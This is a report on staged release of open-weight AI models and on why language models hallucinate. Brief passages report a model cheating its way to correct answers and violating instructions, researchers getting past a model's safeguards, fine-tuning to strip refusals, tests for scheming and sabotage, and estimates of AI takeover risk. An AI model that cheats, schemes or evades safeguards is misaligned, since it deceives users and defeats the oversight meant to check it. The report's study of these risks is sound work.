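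Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, expects the strongest closed models to be so far ahead that governments could use them to find and stop terrorists who misuse open ones. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* doubts that this could happen in time and objects that governments would have to watch people who run open models all over the world.

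## The case for deciding model by model and releasing in stages

Some developers and researchers prefer to decide model by model instead of defaulting to open or closed release. They want developers to test each model, release it as widely as the results justify, and widen access as the world's defences improve. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, but the idea is more important now that open models have real hacking skills.

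Thinking Machines, an American AI company, stated this view in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* in July 2026, after publishing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The paper's rule is to "choose the most open option the evidence supports" at each step.

### Two questions and an order of access

To decide whether a model is safe to release, the developer first has to find out what it can do for a criminal once its refusals are removed. The developer then has to judge whether defenders can cope, for example whether organisations have repaired the software flaws that the model would find. This second judgement can change as defenders repair their systems.

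Defenders prepare by working with capable models, but every new group of users may include someone who will misuse them. Thinking Machines therefore wants access to widen roughly in this order:

1. Vetted defenders use the model on the developer's servers and repair weaknesses before attackers have it, as in Project Glasswing.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune the model on those servers to build their own tools. The winners of a US government contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.
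3. Vetted safety researchers study the weights and the model's inner workings under controlled conditions.
4. The public uses a hosted version while the developer watches for abuse.
5. The developer publishes the weights.

A developer can stop at any step. Hosted fine-tuning gives users many of the benefits of having the weights, but also allows more serious misuse than ordinary hosted access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so it would profit if other developers adopted the second step.

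### The Inkling assessment

Neither Inkling model was among the most capable available, so the company mainly asked how much risk they would add beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful skills easier to use.

The company ran three sets of tests itself. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and measured what the models knew and whether they could apply it in realistic settings. The second used direct requests for harmful content and tasks in which the model uses software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that look similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. Both models' results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

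Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling:

- Scale AI tried to make it break the developer's rules.
- Handshake AI examined how it treats vulnerable users, in areas such as suicide, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous skills in weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and the ability to recognise a test.

The company says they found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open models. Where they tested safeguards, they did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of other open models.

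Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. These versions gave no new uplift. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

That conclusion is reasonable for models well behind the leaders, but the method would work less well for a stronger one. Training a model to comply shows what it can already do, but a determined attacker could also teach it more biology or hacking, as OpenAI did when testing gpt-oss. Comparing a model with existing open models can't show that those models are safe. Thinking Machines expects the balance to change as its models approach the frontier, and it has not yet published the conditions that would stop a release.

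### Zhipu's two-week delay

GLM-5.3 was a harder case because its hacking ability was close to that of the best closed models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop working attacks on real software flaws, it scored 54.4, compared with 24.4 for GLM-5.2, according to Zhipu's model card. Zhipu says in the card that this ability developed faster than it expected. Axios reported, however, that Zhipu had trained the model on hacking exercises. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, says that the company wanted to make the model better at finding flaws, and that the model also became much better at exploiting them.

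Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings and the company strengthened its safeguards. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the third is built into the weights. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay.

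Zhipu has disclosed little about the results, and its model card reports hacking scores but no findings from the safety evaluation. Cornelißen (2026) concluded in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* that outsiders cannot judge what the two weeks achieved. Later tests suggest that the safeguards remained weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Zhipu's competitor Anthropic, used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

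Before it had the results, Zhipu also announced how long the delay would be. This suggests the company had already more or less decided to publish, and was using the time to improve the model and warn defenders.

### Tiers and zones

Thinking Machines and Zhipu each followed rules of their own. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose common standards for all developers. They work at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, and their plan has four levels of access:

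| Tier | Access | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone can have the weights | Most models |
| Verified download | Only approved researchers can have the weights | Models above a danger threshold that have clear scientific value |
| Sandbox | Researchers use the model in an isolated environment and never receive the weights | Research that does not need the weights |
| No release | Outsiders have no access | Models that no other tier makes safe |

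Verified download is modelled on medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give sensitive data only to approved scientists who follow security rules. One careless or dishonest recipient can still leak the model, as happened with LLaMA. A sandbox avoids this danger but limits what researchers can do. Özcan and colleagues accept that the strongest models may eventually belong in the last tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

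A framework that Concordia AI and Zhipu published in November 2026 has more to say about the tests. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, confine it to models near the frontier and ask developers to take these steps before release:

- Attack the model as a criminal with the weights would, by fine-tuning it and editing the weights directly, and record the worst result.
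- Give auditors full access to the weights and the model's internal calculations.
- Compare the model's dangerous abilities with what existing tools and closed models already offer.
- Repeat the relevant tests after any material change, for instance in the training data, the tools the model can use or the form of release.

The results place the model in one of three zones. A green model poses an acceptable risk even if others modify it maliciously, so the developer can publish its weights. A yellow model gets a restricted or staged release, such as hosted access or access for vetted researchers. A red model stays unreleased until the developer has evaluated it again. If a published model later turns out to be red, society can rely only on its own defences.

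Tse and colleagues recommend stricter danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because a closed model's host has controls that reduce some of the risk. They present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged access. Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Zhipu, so the company is partly judging itself.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Tests can show what a model makes possible, but someone still has to decide how much harm is acceptable. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) considers models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Greenblatt estimates that publishing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation.

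Greenblatt thinks these models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. This is relative to a world with good safeguards on closed models and no open models of this kind. An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year (0.001 × 30 million). The rest of the estimate of about 100,000 deaths a year has to come from a larger increase or from rarer, worse outcomes, such as one attack inspiring many others. At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large.

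Open release might be justified despite such deaths if it lowers the risk of AI systems escaping human control and taking over. Greenblatt puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights let outside safety researchers retrain models freely and study their inner workings, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt thinks these benefits probably outweigh the deaths but does not estimate how large the benefits are.

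The other figures do show how large the benefit would need to be. Twenty per cent of 8.2 billion people is about 1.6 billion. To offset 100,000 deaths, one year of open release would have to reduce that toll by about 1 part in 16,000. Changing the assumptions gives:

| Assumption | Reduction needed to break even |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt's figures | 1 part in 16,000 |
| Misuse kills ten times as many people | 1 part in 1,600 |
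| The later death toll is a hundred times lower | 1 part in 160 |
| Open release raises takeover risk overall | Release cannot break even |

The estimate of misuse deaths could be far too low without changing the answer, which depends mostly on whether open release reduces takeover risk at all. With 1.6 billion lives at stake, even a tiny effect on that risk, in either direction, outweighs everything else in the calculation. Greenblatt argues that open release does reduce the risk, but bases this on judgement rather than measurement. Open weights also help outsiders make AI more capable, which Greenblatt considers probably harmful.

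Greenblatt says the case for release would be weaker if governments and companies became much more competent at handling future risks, or if companies gave safety researchers better access to their models. Giving researchers better access is the third step in Thinking Machines' sequence, so staged access might provide much of the research benefit without the deaths.

Given the uncertainty, Greenblatt does not campaign for such releases and advises people worried about takeover not to campaign against them. Greenblatt expects open release to become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by a factor of about 1.5, or can copy themselves and survive without human help.

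### Who sets the thresholds

If developers set the thresholds, they judge their own products. Tse and colleagues recommend weighing four factors together: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how much harm society can absorb. Two companies could apply that advice to the same model and reach opposite decisions. Özcan and colleagues would prefer that government institutes such as AISI develop the thresholds, because formal international standards take too long. Greenblatt calls it "unilateral and aggressive" for a company to publish a model that may be above the bioweapons threshold, unless an impartial body such as a citizens' assembly makes the decision.

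Whoever decides also needs to specify which attackers they are considering. A model that is no help to a state weapons laboratory may help a chemistry student a great deal. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that pre-release risk assessments routinely omit this, and proposes describing the attacker in advance by technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A single profile isn't enough for open models because, as Tse and colleagues point out, a skilled team can remove the safeguards and republish the model for novices.

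Zhang also quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If a developer releases a model whenever its tests find no danger, the decision depends on how thorough the tests were.

### Rivals and short delays

The tiers work only if most developers of capable models adopt them. Özcan and colleagues report that in May 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. The same month, DeepSeek updated its open model R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks, though these do not measure weapons risk directly. If developers consider only how much risk a model adds to what is already available, a careless rival's release also makes their own next model easier to approve. Staged release still has some value, because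 defenders who have worked with a careful developer's model are better prepared for the rival's.

A two-week delay gives defenders little extra time, adding roughly a tenth to the gap of four to seven months that AISI estimated between open and closed models in hacking ability. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has shrunk by far more than a two-week delay can restore.

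Two weeks can be long enough for a first outside test. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American institutes, tested Kimi K3 in the 11 days between its launch and the release of its weights, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, K3 did not run arbitrary code on the target in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20.

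Other assessments came too late to affect the decision to release the weights. CAISI completed its GLM-5.2 report 22 days after Zhipu published the weights, and its GLM-5.3 report appeared 20 days after that model's weights. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 and found that it could carry out multistage attacks and sometimes violated its instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported Irregular's results on 30 October, two months after the model became available to download.

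## Whether false outputs can be eliminated

The theorems on hallucination concern models that do something more useful than always decline to answer. Their conclusions depend on what counts as an error and on what the model must do besides avoid errors. They apply equally to open-weight and hosted models.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* is about arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is not, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers. Kalai and Vempala make the conditions favourable to the model: the training text contains no errors, and each document states at most one fact. They also assume that plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths, and that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. The argument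 then runs as follows:

1. Some true facts are missing from the training text, and a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how many. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, suppose that 20 of every 100 mentions of a birthday in the training text concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. Then about 20% of the mentions in fresh text will be of birthdays that the model has never seen.
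2. A base model learns to imitate text. If it is calibrated, it devotes about as much of its output to unseen birthdays as fresh text would, which is 20%.
3. The model can't tell which of the unseen birthdays are true, and nearly all the possible ones are false. About 20% of the birthdays it generates are therefore wrong.

Calibration here concerns how often a model generates a statement, not its confidence in an answer. A model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur in real text with about that probability, on average.

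With a probability of at least 99%, the bound is:

hallucination rate ≥ M − C − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

- M is the monofact rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training documents.
- C is the model's miscalibration, from 0 for a perfectly calibrated model up to 1.
- F/H is the number of true facts divided by the number of plausible falsehoods.
- n is the number of training documents.

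Kalai and Vempala were considering detailed facts, such as who ate what, where and when, for which false combinations far outnumber true ones. For such facts, the bound is almost exactly 20% if M is 20%, the model is calibrated and the training text is very large. But a birthday alone has only 364 wrong answers, so 300 × F/H is 0.82 and the bound falls below zero.

Kalai and colleagues later proved a version for questions with one right answer each, which suits birthdays better. It subtracts 2/364 (about 0.5 percentage points) instead of 300/364. The allowance for chance becomes (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples, which is about 1.5 points if the training text mentions birthdays 100 million times. A perfectly calibrated model must then get at least 20 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 18% of birthdays wrong. They also proved that some calibrated model has an error rate of at most about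 20.1%, so the bound is close to the best possible.

The same reasoning explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong. Capitals appear many times in the training text, so the monofact rate is near zero and the bound doesn't imply any errors. The reasoning doesn't explain invented references to books and articles, whose real titles usually appear in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the cause, since the weights must also store many other kinds of information. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) takes up this explanation and derives hallucination from limited memory, using a theorem about deciding whether an item belongs to a stored set. Looking titles up in a database would avoid such errors, even if the database came entirely from the training text.

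More training text may not help much with facts that appear once. In many kinds of data, the share of items that appear only once stays roughly constant as the data grows, and developers also delete duplicates. *Innovation* points out that one version of the bound becomes empty when the training text is large enough, but Kalai and Vempala avoid this result by assuming that every unseen statement has the same expected frequency in real text.

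### Testing the prediction

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested these ideas on simple models that predict each word from the one before. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films and varied the monofact rate, the share of facts that appeared only once. As this rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate stayed below the monofact rate because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration from the monofact rate.

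They then fine-tuned small neural networks on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training. This made the models overconfident about the repeated examples, and so less calibrated. In the network T5-Small, the repetition reduced hallucination by roughly 40% without harming the model's ability to complete facts when asked.

The result was weaker for two versions of GPT-2, which are closer in design to today's chatbots. Repeating examples early in training cut their hallucinations by 8–10%, but doing it late made them worse. These experiments support the predicted relationship between rare facts, calibration and hallucination, but a 40% reduction in a modern chatbot would be surprising. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

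### Generating a statement and judging one

The birthday result is a special case of a more general one. Kalai and colleagues compare generating a statement with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid. They imagine a test in which half the statements come from error-free text and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. It classifies a statement as valid if its probability of generating that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. For every base model:

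err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of the test that the model misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the absolute difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/|E| threshold and the share of real text that does.

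The bound has a factor of two because real text makes up only half the test. Suppose again that 20% of the birthday statements in real text are about people the model has never seen. The model has no evidence for any particular date, so it gives each one a low probability and classifies even the true statements as errors. Those true statements are 20% of real text but only 10% of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. About 20% of a calibrated model's own output is also about such people, and nearly all of that is wrong. The bound is therefore 2 × 10%, minus |V|/|E| and δ. |V|/|E| is about 0.5%, because each person has two valid replies, the true date and "I don't know," and 364 wrong dates.

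The model can also make the opposite mistake and classify a false statement as valid. Each false statement has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test. The model classifies one as valid only if its probability of generating that statement is above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the statement's weight in the test.

Standard pre-training pushes δ towards zero. If the statements above the threshold made up too much or too little of the model's output, scaling their probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, and training would normally make that adjustment. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. The base model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test but became less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some outputs and penalise others.

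The inequality also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. Trigram models, an older design, predict each word from the two words before it. The sentence "She lost it and was completely out of…" should end with "her mind," and the same sentence about a man with "his mind." A trigram model predicts the next word from "out of" alone in both cases. If the two sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

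Better models can eliminate some errors, such as miscounting the letters in a word. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK partly because it processes text in chunks (D, EEP, SEE and K) instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. However, reasoning cannot supply missing facts, such as a birthday that was not in the model's training data.

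### The argument that every model errs somewhere

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a broader conclusion by a different method. They define a model as any computer program that gives an output for every input. They assume that each question has exactly one correct answer and count any other output as a hallucination. Their proof adapts diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

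Imagine a list of all the models in some family and a list of all possible questions. A small corner of the table might look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | no | yes |
| Model B | no | no | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | yes |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

Xu and colleagues choose each correct answer to differ from the diagonal entry for that question, so model A is wrong on question 1, model B on question 2 and model C on question 3. The list can include every stage of every model's training, so further training doesn't help. They then strengthen the result by choosing each correct answer to differ from the outputs of all the models up to that point in the list, which makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

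The proof is valid, but it supports a much weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests. Xu and colleagues choose the correct answers only after seeing what the models answer. The proof requires these correct answers to be computable, so a program could answer all of the questions correctly, although a different set of questions would defeat that program. The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination whenever the question has another answer, so a model that always abstains would be hallucinating constantly without ever stating a falsehood.

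*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger theorem, that one fixed assignment of acceptable answers makes every language model err on infinitely many inputs, whatever its design or training data. The paper also argues that infinitely many errors can still be rare. Suppose a model answers every question of up to 10,000 words correctly and every longer one wrongly. It errs on infinitely many questions, but if only one question in a million is that long, its error rate is one in a million.

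According to the 2025 paper, errors can become negligible in this way if the training data are good and plentiful enough. This is compatible with the birthday bound, which concerns a model trained on limited data. Far more than one in a million questions to a chatbot are about facts that appeared once or never in its training data. How often a chatbot is wrong in practice therefore depends heavily on the shortage of data and has little to do with the computability theorem.

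### What a model gives up by avoiding errors

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that would not hallucinate because it has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system is badly calibrated in the sense of the theorems, since its output looks nothing like ordinary text, but an assistant doesn't have to imitate ordinary text. Post-training can make a model behave more like this system.

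The theorems don't cover summaries that contradict their source either. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason why these must occur, since a program that could recognise the contradiction could discard the summary. Searching the web or a database also helps with many rare facts. But Kalai and colleagues note that some questions have no available answer, however capable the model or good its search tools. A model that answers every question will therefore never be 100% accurate, but a model can abstain from questions it can't answer.

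Making a model more cautious about false outputs also makes it answer less. Earlier theoretical work found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) describes this tradeoff more precisely. In its setting, an algorithm sees examples from an unknown formal language (a set of strings defined by rules) and must generate new strings in that language. Allowing a higher error rate makes it possible to handle some collections of languages that no algorithm can handle at a lower rate. Formal languages are much simpler than knowledge of the world, so this result doesn't give an error rate for chatbots.

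More concretely, caution might keep models from making scientific discoveries. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that a discovery is by definition absent from the training text, just as a hallucination is. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, models could make almost no discoveries. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of promising conjectures, each with a probability between α and β of being true.

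If each of a model's conjectures has a probability between α and β of being true, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations is between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β). At a probability of 50%, the model makes one discovery for each hallucination on average. At 10%, it makes one discovery for every nine hallucinations. The model can improve the ratio only by proposing safer conjectures, which are usually less original.

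Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained models from two open-weight families to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. They counted it as a discovery when a model reproduced a result published after its training data ended. Models made more discoveries when their training sets contained more facts that appeared only once. These facts raise the minimum rate of hallucination, but they also seem to help a model make discoveries.

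Even so, the trade-off is less severe than the word "hallucination" suggests. A chemist can test a formula that a model proposes. If the model presents the formula as a conjecture, it has not stated a falsehood as fact, and a wrong guess wastes only the time needed to check it. The trade-off is more severe when the user wants an answer to act on, such as the right dose of a drug.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

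Post-trained models still often guess when they could avoid a falsehood by abstaining or expressing doubt. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Under this scoring, always guessing gives a model the highest expected score, however unsure it is.

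"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten influential tests and finds that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives some, but its marking scheme may still rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains invented facts. This can greatly affect rankings. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

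The alternative is to charge for mistakes. The person setting the test picks a confidence threshold t and tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. With an 80% chance it scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. Other thresholds give:

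| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score if 60% likely to be right | Average score if 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, already used in some school examinations. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, and that developers should score the main tests this way instead of adding more specialised tests of hallucination. Stating the penalty makes the marking fair, because the right amount of caution depends on the situation. For example, an invented weight limit for a lift does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym.

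They tried this on four leading models with a simple remedy for hallucination. The model answers a question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, it abstains. GPT-5's average scores were typical:

| Scoring | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, scoring not stated | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Wrong answers cost 1, scoring not stated | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Accuracy, scoring stated | 0.50 | 0.51 |
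| Wrong answers cost 1, scoring stated | 0.18 | 0.30 |

On ordinary accuracy the remedy looks harmful, because it discards some lucky guesses along with the errors. Once the question states the scoring, it helps in both cases. (When errors cost nothing, the remedy picks the better of the two answers and doesn't abstain.)

The experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a useful remedy look bad, but not how often developers have rejected such remedies for that reason. The claim that hallucination persists because of test scores therefore remains partly conjecture. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that abstains correctly when a test states the penalty for an error may still guess in ordinary conversation.

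### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Better scoring can help only if a model has some internal signal that separates what it has learned from what it is making up. There is good evidence of such signals in several studies cited by Kalai and Vempala, in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's internal activity, from the probabilities it gave to words, or by asking it further questions. Kalai and Vempala see no conflict with their theorem, because even an ideal model would hallucinate if its only goal were to predict text. Predicting text well means producing plausible details whether or not they are true.

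Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. It examined features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognisable concepts. It found that some features favour declining to answer and are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activated other features that suppressed these default ones, and the model answered. With an invented name, Michael Batkin, the default features stayed active and the model replied that it had no record of such a person.

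When the researchers then activated the features for known answers while asking about Batkin, the model generated the claim that he played chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answer.

The mechanism can fail without any intervention when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The researchers think the model recognised his name, which suppressed its tendency to decline, although it could not recall a suitable paper. This kind of hallucination may be worst for moderately famous people, whose names are common in the training text but whose details appear only once.

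This evidence is limited to a few examples in one model, and the researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Research continues on how models choose between answering and abstaining, for instance in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026). If a model's signals of ignorance are usable but imperfect, training should be able to make it abstain more often when it should, though not always.

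### Training models to abstain

Telling a model that errors will be penalized has worked poorly. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong, even where abstaining would have scored better. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they rarely abstained even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points. With that penalty, a model that gets 90% of its answers right averages 0.9 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1 points a question, whereas one that never answers scores 0.

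The models that Kalai and colleagues tested on factual questions nearly always abstained more as the threshold stated in their instructions rose, but they still didn't abstain enough. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models had negative scores without the remedy and would have scored higher by never answering.

One likely reason is that much of post-training uses the same scoring as the tests. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model commonly receives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so training never favours abstaining over a guess. *Honesty over Accuracy* added a penalty for errors to this reward and trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The model learned to answer puzzles it could solve reliably and to abstain on others.

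Several versions of the model were trained with different penalties, and each tended to do best on tests whose penalty was close to the one used in its training. A developer who trains a model with a fixed penalty therefore has to choose one level of caution for all users. Stating the threshold in each question is meant to let the same model guess more readily in a quiz than in a clinic, but models would have to learn to follow the threshold better than they do now.

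*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model a reward for saying "I don't know." Across several models and datasets, changing the size of that reward directly controlled the tradeoff between accuracy and hallucination. As the theory predicts, a larger reward removes wrong answers but also some low-confidence right ones. Anyone who has a model's weights can make or reverse this adjustment.

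Training of this kind can also teach a model to abstain on everything. All its attempts at a question then earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning that compares those attempts can no longer improve the model. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a collapse in training that penalises errors and lets the model abstain, and proposes a fix.

Most of this training also relies on questions whose answers a program can check. But a biography or legal memo may contain dozens of claims, some certain and some doubtful. The model should usually complete such a task and either leave out the doubtful claims or mark them as uncertain. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories of right, wrong and abstain don't capture an answer such as "I would guess that…", and that tests still need a way to score it.

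## How often models state falsehoods, and whether open models do so more

Testers measure hallucination in several ways, and the same model can score well on one measure and badly on another. The measures differ mainly in whether they divide the number of wrong answers by all the questions in the test or only by those the model tried to answer. For summaries, testers usually count how many contain at least one claim that the original document does not support.

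### The choice of denominator

In September 2025 Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Both models are now out of date, but the results still clearly illustrate the effect of abstaining. The first three rows below are OpenAI's own figures, and the rest are calculated from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 22% | 24% |
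| Wrong answers | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |
| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer half the questions, which let it give about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini and almost as many right ones. It therefore looks much better than o4-mini when errors are measured as a share of all questions, but more than half of the answers it did give were false.

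The fifth row shows what the testing company Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all. The rate measures caution, not the chance that an answer is false, and it can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gives 10 wrong answers and abstains on 30 questions, for a rate of 25%. If a new version learns the answers to 20 of those 30, the rate doubles to 50%, although the number of false statements stays the same.

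Long texts raise a different problem because they contain many claims. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a legal memo with 50 claims has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Testers decide whether a memo with one error counts as mostly right or as a failure. Artificial Analysis has a version of a test from the legal AI company Harvey, with 120 tasks, that gives no credit to work containing a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. The company Wisedocs has a 60-question test on long medical records that also fails any answer that contradicts the record.

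### Short factual questions in late 2026

SimpleQA no longer distinguishes between the best models. Kalai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some models already scored nearly 100% on it. Those models presumably used web search, since the two in the table scored far lower.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, intended to measure both how much a model can recall and whether it abstains when it cannot recall the answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software engineering. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares each response with the correct answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model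 that abstains on everything scores 0.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67. At its highest setting it answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must get about 12% wrong and give partial answers or abstain on the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, because that rate counts wrong answers as a share of only the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly.

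Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so it answers at most about 4% of all the questions wrongly, a third of Fable's figure or less. However, Fable at different settings has the three highest net scores, the lowest of which is 64. Gemini's net score can't be higher than that, so it answers at most about 66% of the questions correctly. For a first look at an unfamiliar subject, someone might well prefer Fable. Gemini seems the better choice where a wrong answer is much worse than none, as with a drug dose.

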